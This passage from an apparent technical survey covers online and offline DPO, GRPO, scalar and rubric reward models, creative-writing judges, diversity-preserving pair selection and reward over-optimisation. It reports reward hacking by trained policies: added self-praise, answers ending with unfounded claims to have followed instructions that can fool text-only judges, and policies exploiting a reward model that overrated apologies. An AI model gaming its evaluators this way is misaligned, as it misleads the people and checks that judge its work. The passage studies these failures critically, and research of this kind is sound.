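Preference data can be a poor guide to whether a response meets constraints, even when the data was designed for instruction following. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes an abandoned attempt to test constraint checkers on LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which one response is labelled as following the instruction better. LLMBar was unsuitable because the preferred response did not necessarily obey the instruction.

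### Reasoning before answering

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained policies to write out their reasoning before answering ordinary chat requests. The reward model scores only the answer, so the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;(z,y) \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Training still changes how the policy reasons, because reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers becomes more likely.

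The Princeton team first fine-tuned each policy on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had asked to write a plan before each answer. They then trained the policies with DPO, PPO or GRPO on about 7,500 WildChat prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For every run with reasoning, they trained a matching policy without it.

They call their DPO "on-policy", but it is offline by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, because all eight responses to each prompt came from the policy as it was before DPO began. PPO and GRPO sampled new responses throughout training. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

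| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | Creative writing | IFBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | −7.0 | 55.0 | 23.8 | 75.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 34.5 | 14.3 | 78.7 | 24.8 | 72.3 |
| Then DPO | 45.1 | 29.7 | 81.6 | 25.2 | 69.3 |
| Then PPO | 58.2 | 46.8 | 85.3 | 24.1 | 54.9 |
| Then GRPO | 58.7 | 50.4 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 57.1 |
| SFT and GRPO, no reasoning | 45.6 | 42.0 | 83.6 | 21.1 | 61.2 |

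With GRPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 27 points, while IFBench fell by five of its 294 prompts, which could be chance. The 18-point drop on IFEval is much stronger evidence that the policy had become worse at obeying constraints. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response obeys a rule such as "do not use commas". That cannot be the whole explanation, because WildReward's policy started from the same Llama model, was also trained only on learned scores, and gained three points on IFEval. But its chat scores rose much less, so the amount of training may matter here, as it did in maths.

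#### DPO beside GRPO

DPO improved chat less than GRPO did, but it also did less harm to the model's ability to follow constraints. Starting from the fine-tuned policy, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 11 points and lowered the IFEval score by 3, while GRPO raised AlpacaEval by 24 and lowered IFEval by 15. Both ran for about 120 updates, assuming DPO used one pair per prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues report that GRPO scored about five points higher than DPO on average across models and benchmarks.

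In Meta's chat runs, refreshing the responses was enough to raise DPO's AlpacaEval win rate by more than 20 points, so GRPO's lead over offline DPO does not show that it would beat online DPO. Stale responses hurt DPO most when the starting policy was weakest. Applied directly to the Llama base model, DPO with reasoning reached only 4.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.0% for GRPO. A base model seldom writes a good answer, so a single round of sampling gives DPO few good responses to learn from.

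#### Creative writing scores

On the writing benchmark, Creative Writing v3, models write 96 story chapters under various constraints, and GPT-4.1 grades them from 0 to 100. The GRPO policy scored 84.3, above GPT-4o's 77.8. However, imitating Gemini had already produced 24 of the 29 points gained before the reward model was used. Reasoning made little difference to the final score, and it lowered the score of the policy built on the Llama base model from 84.2 to 80.9.

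DPO did better than GRPO on writing in one case. When training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model fine-tuned with reasoning, DPO raised the writing score from 69.5 to 74.8, while GRPO lowered it to 65.7.

#### Changing the reward model or the prompts

The Princeton team also changed the reward model and the prompts separately, using GRPO with reasoning on the Llama base model after fine-tuning. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a multiple-choice knowledge test.

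| Reward model | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | Creative writing | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 29.7 | −1.6 | 75.1 | 17.0 | 61.1 |
| Skywork, first version | WildChat | 52.3 | 38.1 | 80.9 | 15.6 | 61.7 |
| Skywork, second version | WildChat | 53.2 | 40.9 | 80.4 | 19.7 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | WildChat | 43.3 | −5.9 | 63.3 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, first version | UltraFeedback | 47.3 | 35.5 | 78.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
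| Skywork, first version | Random Tulu 3 | 42.7 | 22.2 | 76.4 | 16.3 | 59.5 |

Replacing Skywork with ArmoRM removed the gain on WildBench and lowered the policy's writing score by 12 points. The policy's AlpacaEval win rate still rose by 14 points, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have judged the run a success. ArmoRM may do better with DPO, as it did for Peng and colleagues, because DPO does not use the size of ArmoRM's scores.

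Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can raise chat scores without harming other skills. Their results only partly support this, because the policy trained with the newer Skywork reward model had the best chat scores but lost 13 points on MMLU-Redux. That test has 5,700 questions, so the loss is not sampling noise.

The choice of prompts mattered less than the choice of reward model (Skywork or ArmoRM), but it still changed AlpacaEval scores by up to 10 points. The team attributes the weaker results to UltraFeedback's simple prompts and to the many maths and jailbreak prompts in the Tulu 3 mixture. No set of prompts clearly changed IFBench scores.

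### Checklists and rubrics

Checklist rewards evaluate each requirement in an instruction separately, to catch violations that the reward model misses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build preference pairs for 130,000 WildChat instructions.

1. Small Qwen models answer the instruction with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads their answers, lists the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
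2. The policy writes two responses at a temperature of 1.3.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model grades each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the program averages the grades. If code can check the requirement, a pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the program averages this with the model's grade.
4. The weighted average over all questions decides which response is chosen. Training keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

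Suppose an instruction asks for exactly 60 words (weight 100) in a friendly tone (weight 50). Response A has 60 words and a slightly stiff tone, and the judge grades it 90 for length and 70 for tone. Response B has 75 words and a warm tone, but the judge, which cannot count words, grades it 90 for both. B therefore wins with a weighted average of 90 to A's 83. The word-count check raises A's length grade to 95 and lowers B's to 45, so A wins by 87 to 60.

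The team then ran offline DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with scalar reward models and with the 72-billion-parameter judge giving one overall grade.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later trained smaller models to write and apply such criteria. Their rubrics separate hard rules, which the prompt states, from principles such as originality. To create training data, they had a language model compare a preferred response with a rejected one and write criteria that explained the difference. They discarded any rubric that did not reproduce the original preference when applied. The resulting model, Rubric-RM, writes a rubric for each prompt and then picks the better of two responses. They also used Rubric-RM for offline DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared their policy with the published checklist results.

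| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 72B judge, one overall grade | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
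| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | – | 41.3 | 53.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test constraints that usually need a judge. The AlpacaEval figures control for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style.

Checklists beat both scalar reward models on the three constraint tests, but Skywork was better on the two chat benchmarks. The title's claim therefore holds for following constraints but not for a judge's preferences. The most informative comparison is between the same 72-billion-parameter judge with and without the checklist and its code checks, because nothing else differs. Adding them turned a slight loss on FollowBench into a gain of four points.

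Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise. When Liu and colleagues tested the released checklist policy on InFoBench, they measured 81.5 instead of 84.1. They also report that Rubric-RM's policy scored 30.3 on IFBench, compared with 22.4 and 22.8 for two of the Princeton policies. The untrained Qwen model scored 28.2 in the Princeton tests, so most of that gap arose because the Princeton training lowered the score, while Rubric-RM's gain is about six prompts.

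Checklist grading also takes far more compute than a scalar score. Grading the filtered WildChat set took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 grades per question, and 40 hours with five. Five grades were enough for IFEval and InFoBench but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

#### A judge that runs code

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge, ReVeR, that scores one response at a time and can run Python to count words or letters. It writes the rubric from the instruction alone. It scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. If $h$ is the number of hard rules that a response obeys and $\bar p$ is its average score on the principles, the reward is

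$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}.$$

The second term is always below 1, so the principles affect the ranking only among responses that obey the same number of hard rules. A response that obeys two rules and averages 80 on the principles scores 2.79, while one that obeys a single rule and has a perfect average on the principles scores 1.99.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with ReVeR and with Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric model that judges responses only by reading them. For DPO, each pair consisted of the best and worst of eight responses. Only the GRPO runs are described as online.

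| Training | IFEval, strict | IFBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 33.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | 73.9 | 34.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 63.4 | 35.4 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, DPO | 77.1 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| ReVeR, GRPO | 76.0 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

After GRPO training with Rubric-ARM, 56 of the policy's 541 IFEval responses ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one for the untrained policy. Such a claim can mislead a judge that only reads the text, but it does not affect a word count. The comparison supports giving a rubric judge tools, but it cannot show that rubrics beat scalar scores because it included no scalar reward model. The IFBench scores are also not comparable with Princeton's, where the same untrained model scored 28.2.

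None of these studies tested fully online DPO with rubrics. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) likewise used rubric scores to build pairs for offline DPO and as rewards for online GRPO. The closest to fully online DPO is *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which used iterative DPO to train a model that answers questions about images. Choosing pairs by rubric raised the model's average score from 81.1 to 82.7, while filtering by the outcome alone lowered it to 75.8.

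Online DPO can apply the same idea with less compute by checking constraints with code, ranking responses by how many they satisfy, and breaking ties with a scalar reward model. This needs no language-model judge, but it covers only constraints that code can check. A fixed rubric also has gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. The survey uses this proof to argue against scalar rewards, but it applies equally to fixed rubrics.

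### When the judge shares the reward model's tastes

A gain measured by a judge can reflect better answers or a bias the judge shares with the reward model. In the earlier calculation for the best of eight responses, half of the winner's score of 2.0 was error. If that error came from a bias toward headings, a judge with the same bias would measure an improvement of 2.0, and a judge without it would measure 1.0. More test prompts would make both estimates more precise but would not show which was right.

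Length control only partly corrects for the shared preference for longer answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one policy's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length the prompts asked for. Length control also does not correct for formatting, tone or self-praise. In the Princeton runs on the Llama base model, GRPO with reasoning made answers about 170 words longer, which length control could correct for, but it also raised the share of answers containing self-praise by 22 percentage points.

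Style control also adjusts for formatting such as headings and lists. It reduced the Arena-Hard gain of the GRPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM from 9.1 points to 2.5. Developers should report the gain with and without style control, since a large gap between the two suggests that much of the gain comes from presentation.

To check their results, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the source of the fine-tuning answers. The chat scores barely changed, even though OpenAI models were the judges for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A strong preference for OpenAI-style answers is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. The check does not test whether the gains come from preferences that the judges share with Skywork, which supplied the reward in both cases.

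The second check was a blind human ranking of answers to 50 WildBench prompts. The raters preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy with reasoning to the one without in 62% of comparisons. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The raters also preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the policy without reasoning in 60% of comparisons. The automatic judge, however, scored that policy higher than Llama on the full benchmark, 33.2 to 16.3. This disagreement could also be due to chance. Detecting a true 60% preference about four times in five would take about 200 human comparisons.

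## Creative writing

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, and most chat requests involve facts or constraints that make some responses clearly wrong. A story usually has no correct answer or clear errors of this kind, so which of two stories is labelled as better depends on taste. Readers' tastes differ, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, a reward model that ranks A higher still doesn't match the preference of the other 30%.

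*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which expert writers largely agreed on how to rank poems and prose, so taste is not arbitrary. A bigger difficulty for online DPO is that stories can be good in many ways, but a reward model ranks them all on a single scale. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and found that the more popular story often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. A policy trained on such preferences could learn to end every story with a twist. Readers would tire of this, but the reward model processes only one or two stories at a time, so the repetition would not lower the policy's reward.

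### How tests judge writing

The Princeton study took its writing scores from Creative Writing v3, one of the EQ-Bench tests. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* describes the standard version, in which the tested model responds to each of 32 prompts three times. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades each text against a rubric and then compares texts from different models in pairs. Glicko-2, a rating system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, turns the wins and their margins into a ranking. The test penalises showy vocabulary but does not correct for a judge that favours its own writing. The Princeton team used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so its scores are not comparable with those from the standard version.

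Another approach is to use only the writing requests from a general chat benchmark. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of generative reward models, uses 1,959 such pairs from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, objects that LMArena users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident, polished prose over coherence. It describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. Surge AI has an interest in this criticism because its own benchmark uses slower comparisons by expert writers, but a quick reader could easily miss such an error. WildReward's claim about creative writing is not based on either kind of test.

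### How often reward models pick the better story

Three recent tests measure how well reward models judge creative writing. LitBench contains 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, and Reddit users' votes decide which story in each pair is better. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese that trained annotators scored for creativity, style and emotional effect. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, which requires the reward model to find the best of four stories. Four language models voted on most of its labels, and people then checked them.

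| Test | Guessing | Models not trained on stories | Models trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 50% | Judges: 58–73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 50% | Scalar reward models: 52.7% on average; judges: 53.9%; reasoning reward models: 64.6% | – |
| StoryRMB | 25% | Skywork: 31–33%; ArmoRM: 49.7%; GPT-4o: 66.3% | 61–75% |

#### Reddit votes

Votes reflect more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They kept a pair only if the preferred story had clearly more votes and was posted later, so longer exposure could not explain its lead. Preferred stories were still longer in 65% of pairs, so the team removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. The filters made a large difference. A small reward model trained on about 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy, and one trained on a million pairs without the length correction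 levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. The full set of filters left 43,827 training pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on them reached 78% accuracy.

That model was much less accurate on stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Online readers preferred the story it ranked best in 57% of comparisons and the one it ranked worst in 41%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 are nearly five standard deviations apart, so these should have been among the easiest pairs to rank. An online DPO program would form the same kind of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between readers, but a policy trained on such pairs would still get a weak signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is the standard judge for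 Creative Writing v3 and was the most accurate untrained judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance on the same pairs.

#### Pairs without obvious errors

Ying and colleagues removed responses with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. They conclude that ordinary reward models mostly detect errors and that recognising good writing may require reasoning. The results support this less strongly than the summary suggests, because the headline accuracy of 81.8% for reasoning models is a single model's score in English. The average over all three reasoning models and both languages is 64.6%.

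RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance, so the claim that scalar models do no better than chance is also too simple. The average is lower because other scalar models scored below 50%. One of the four scalar models was AceMath-7B-RM, the specialist maths model. Its English results match those of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The wide swings between genres partly reflect small samples. For example, AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is two correct answers out of eleven.

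#### A preference for machine-written stories

Xia and colleagues at Tsinghua found that existing reward models were less accurate when a person had written the better story and language models had written the others. Online DPO with such a reward model could push a policy further towards the style of other language models. They therefore built about 100,000 training pairs. In some, the rejected story was a machine rewrite of a human one, with a change such as a different ending. In others, language models wrote both stories, but only one model had access to the human author's continuation. Training on these pairs raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 53.5% to 75.0%.

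ArmoRM scored far higher than Skywork on StoryRMB, but in the Princeton study's GRPO runs, the model trained with ArmoRM was weaker at creative writing than the one trained with Skywork. The two tests differed in their labels, their judge and how they used the reward scores, so the conflicting results do not show which test is wrong.

#### Does reasoning help?

The evidence conflicts on whether models judge stories better when they reason first. Ying and colleagues got their best results from models that reason before answering, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) builds a reward model that analyses coherence, originality and emotional engagement before it picks a story. But Fein and colleagues found that adding reasoning copied from GPT-4.1 lowered a generative reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

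### Training policies with generative reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning also helps when the reward model labels pairs for online DPO. They varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model, using only Qwen3 models.

1. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs, in both orders. This "Gold" evaluator outputs only a verdict, A or B, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
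2. The Gold evaluator relabelled about 22,000 other pairs of human-written stories.
3. Reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these labels. The answer-only versions learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the verdict. The reasoning versions wrote out their reasoning first and learned by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict.
4. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained by online DPO for about 460 steps, with $\beta = 0.02$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The reward model judged each pair in both orders, and the program dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled out.
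5. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the Gold evaluator compared stories from different checkpoints.

The program trained on batches of 64 pairs, so it could make up to three updates before the policy generated new stories. In Meta's terms, this is semi-online DPO with a very short interval.

The team converted the Gold evaluator's verdicts into Elo ratings, which fit a Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. For two checkpoints with ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$,

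$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead in rating means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 300-point lead means winning 85%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only when the ratings come from the same set of comparisons.

#### More accurate judges, weaker policies

The reasoning models agreed with the Gold labels more often than the answer-only models at every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.0% to 83.2%, whereas fine-tuning it on a larger model's reasoning raised accuracy to only 64.7%. The copied reasoning in LitBench may therefore have been a poor test of what reasoning can do.

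The order usually reversed in policy training. The table shows the Elo lead of the policy trained with the answer-only model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, and the second uses the average of its best five.

| Policy | Reward model | Lead at the peak | Lead over the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
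| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The answer-only model was ahead in seven of the eight settings, and clearly ahead in five. Its average lead at the peak was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

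These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons. The team ran each setting once, and ratings can move a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average lead in the table. The average of the best five checkpoints is therefore the safer measure, though here too the same evaluator both selects and rates the checkpoints.

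Further training can also make a reward model less useful for training a policy, even as its accuracy rises. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model at several points during its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

#### Size, training time and beta

Larger reward models helped even when they were already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only labels, replacing the 4-billion-parameter reward model with the 14-billion one raised the best-five rating from 1,467 to 1,630. Doubling the policy's size instead raised it to 1,645. The pattern was less regular for reasoning models, where the 8-billion version did slightly better than the 14-billion one. The team also fitted a formula in which each doubling of an answer-only reward model adds about 136 points. However,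 the formula has six coefficients fitted to 16 runs, so it is a poor basis for predicting other sizes.

Policies trained with the reasoning model lost more of their gains by the end of the run, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. Larger policies also started to decline sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their peak at the end. The number of training steps that suits a smaller policy may therefore be too many for a larger one.

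Low values of $\beta$ gave the highest ratings. With an answer-only reward model, the peak rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, the lowest value tested and below the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that worked in the chat and summarisation runs described earlier. This result shows only that constraining the model less closely to the reference model raised ratings from an evaluator that shared the reward model's preferences.

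#### Possible explanations

Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the reasoning model's advantage may not carry over to new kinds of text. They measured accuracy on human-written stories, but during training the reward model evaluates stories written by a policy that keeps changing. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so the model may have learned reasoning that leads to the right label on Reddit stories but is unreliable elsewhere.

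Average accuracy also hides which pairs a reward model gets wrong. For a pair with log-ratio gap $\Delta_\theta$, the correct label gives the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$ and the wrong one $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$. The gradients of these losses differ by

$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta,$$

which depends on the pair. Two reward models with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in different directions. They may also disagree with themselves on different pairs when the order changes, and so leave different pairs to train on.

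The study does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because the two kinds of reward model differed in training method as well as in output. One used supervised fine-tuning and the other used GRPO. An attempt to reward the reasoning models for consistency had no effect. The program doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the majority was right in both orders, but the version of GRPO used here divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so doubling all the correct ones cancels out.

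#### How much depends on the Gold evaluator

The Gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning, like the reward models that did better. Policies trained with those reward models may have learned to write in ways that the Gold evaluator scores highly but readers don't prefer.

A small check with another judge gives this suspicion some support. Raychev and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare stories from the best checkpoints in two settings. Both settings used a 4-billion-parameter policy, but one used 4-billion-parameter reward models and the other 14-billion-parameter ones. The judge preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which the team calls inconclusive. This split is too even to show which policy is better, but it is well below what the answer-only policy's Elo leads imply. With the smaller reward models,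 its lead of 135 points implies that it should win about 68% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. With the larger ones, its lead of 269 points implies 82%, but it won 25 of 40. Both predictions lie outside the 95% intervals for the new judge's results. The Gold evaluator therefore probably exaggerates the difference, at least by this judge's standards, though no person compared the stories.

The answer-only reward model is the better first choice even if both kinds produce models that write equally well, because it needs far less compute for each judgement.

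### How training narrows style and plot

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only reward model of the same size, the best checkpoint received a high rating even though 94% of its stories had the same opening line. The Gold evaluator compared stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not penalise an opening repeated across prompts.

The DPO objective explains much of this, because its exact optimum reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model chooses among four plots with equal probability, and one scores 0.05 more than the others, that plot's share rises from 25% to 35% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 80% at $\beta = 0.02$. Always choosing the higher-scoring story can raise the share further.

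Online training can make the narrowing worse, because the training pairs become more alike as the policy's stories do. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, demonstrated this with a single prompt for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature did not solve this, because quality fell sharply.

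The team then trained the policy with a program that checked only that the output had the correct format. The table shows the share of valid answers in 10,000 outputs that were unique, averaged over the three items. DivPO is the team's method, and the table uses the version that measures rarity by word frequency.

| Training | Unique answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
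| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DPO reduced the original variety by nearly two-thirds, although the reward did not favour any name over another. A policy can therefore lose variety even when the reward model does not favour particular plots, but a reward model that does would add to the loss.

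### Diverse Preference Optimization

DivPO keeps the DPO loss and changes only how it chooses pairs. After the reward model scores the responses to a prompt, DivPO pairs a rare, high-scoring response with a common, low-scoring one.

1. The program forms two groups. Responses within $\rho$ per cent of the score range from the top are candidates for the chosen response, and those within $\rho$ per cent from the bottom are candidates for the rejected one.
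2. It takes the most unusual response from the top group as the chosen one and the least unusual from the bottom group as the rejected one.

At $\rho = 0$ this is the same as pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and at $\rho = 50$ every response is a candidate. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its improbability under the policy, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, how rarely its words occur in the other responses, and an assessment by a larger language model.

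In the group of eight responses used earlier to compare pairing rules, the scores ran from 7.9 for A to 2.4 for H, a range of 5.5, so $\rho = 30$ allows a distance of 1.65 from either end. A, B, C and D are then candidates for the chosen response, and D is chosen if it is the most unusual, despite its lower score. H is the only candidate for the rejected response, because its very low score stretches the range. One broken response can therefore prevent the method from discouraging a common plot. Unlike highest-against-lowest pairing, the rule depends on the distances between scores.

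#### Results on stories

For stories, the policy learned the smaller task of listing five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Before training, the team drew 100 lists for each of 5,000 titles and scored them with ArmoRM. They then trained the policy offline. Rarity in the table is based on the policy's own probabilities. The table also shows the average number of different words in 16 lists, out of a possible 80, and how often ArmoRM preferred the trained policy's list to the starting policy's.

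| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10$ | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 20$ | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30$ | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 40$ | 64.6 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50$ | 72.1 | 39.7% |

According to the paper's summary, DivPO produces stories with 74.6% more variety than DPO at a similar win rate. That figure comes from DivPO at $\rho = 30$, where its win rate is 16 points lower than DPO's. At $\rho = 10$, the win rates match and the gain in variety is about 10%. DivPO offers a better trade-off than DPO, but larger gains in variety still lower the win rate.

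To get full stories, the team had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph for each of the lists. With lists from DivPO at $\rho = 30$, 16 paragraphs contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the starting policy. ArmoRM scored the DivPO stories slightly lower on average than the starting policy's. Word counts are a poor guide to plot, though. The paper includes four sample stories from each method for the title "The City of Lost Sounds". All four DPO stories and three of the four DivPO stories begin by placing the reader in that city. The DivPO samples have a richer vocabulary, including apparent inventions such as "Chimarera", which a measure based on improbability would favour.

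ArmoRM both chose the training pairs and measured the quality, and no readers took part, so the quality figures are weak evidence about good writing. The study also didn't test online DPO with a learned reward model, since its online runs used the format checker and its runs with a learned reward model were offline. A developer trying this combination could start with $\rho$ between 10 and 20, and should read a sample of openings and endings across different prompts, because the number of different words can rise while every story keeps the same structure.

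Other methods build variety into the training objective instead of the preference pairs. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) modifies the DPO loss, on the grounds that creative work must also be novel, surprising and good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards quality and diversity together during reinforcement learning. On competition maths, its 4-billion-parameter policy beat a GRPO policy by 3.5 points on the first attempt and by 7.6 points when one correct answer in 128 attempts was enough. More variety therefore did not reduce accuracy where a program could check the answer. For stories, training relies on the reward model to separate good unusual responses from bad ones, and it may be least reliable on unusual responses.

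## Detecting and correcting over-optimisation

Online DPO can over-optimise even though its loss ignores the size of the reward model's scores, because errors that change the ranking carry over into the preference pairs. If the reward model overrates apologies, apologetic responses rank highest among the samples for a prompt and become the chosen responses, and each update makes apologies more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in reinforcement learning where a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

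Fresh sampling speeds up over-optimisation. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's responses contain an apology, and that the reward model always scores a response with an apology above one without. If each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses, apologies decide about 8% of the pairs. If training raises the share of apologetic responses to 10%, apologies decide 57% of the new pairs, and at 30% they decide 94%. In offline DPO the figure stays at 8% because the pairs are fixed. Fresh responses help the policy find whatever the reward model scores highly, including features that don't make a response better.

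Once nearly every response contains an apology, the pairs no longer differ in this respect, so training stops favouring apologies. Training can keep favouring longer responses, because some response in each group is always longer than the others.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them, with either PPO or best-of-N selection. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the ground-truth score rose and then fell.

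If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

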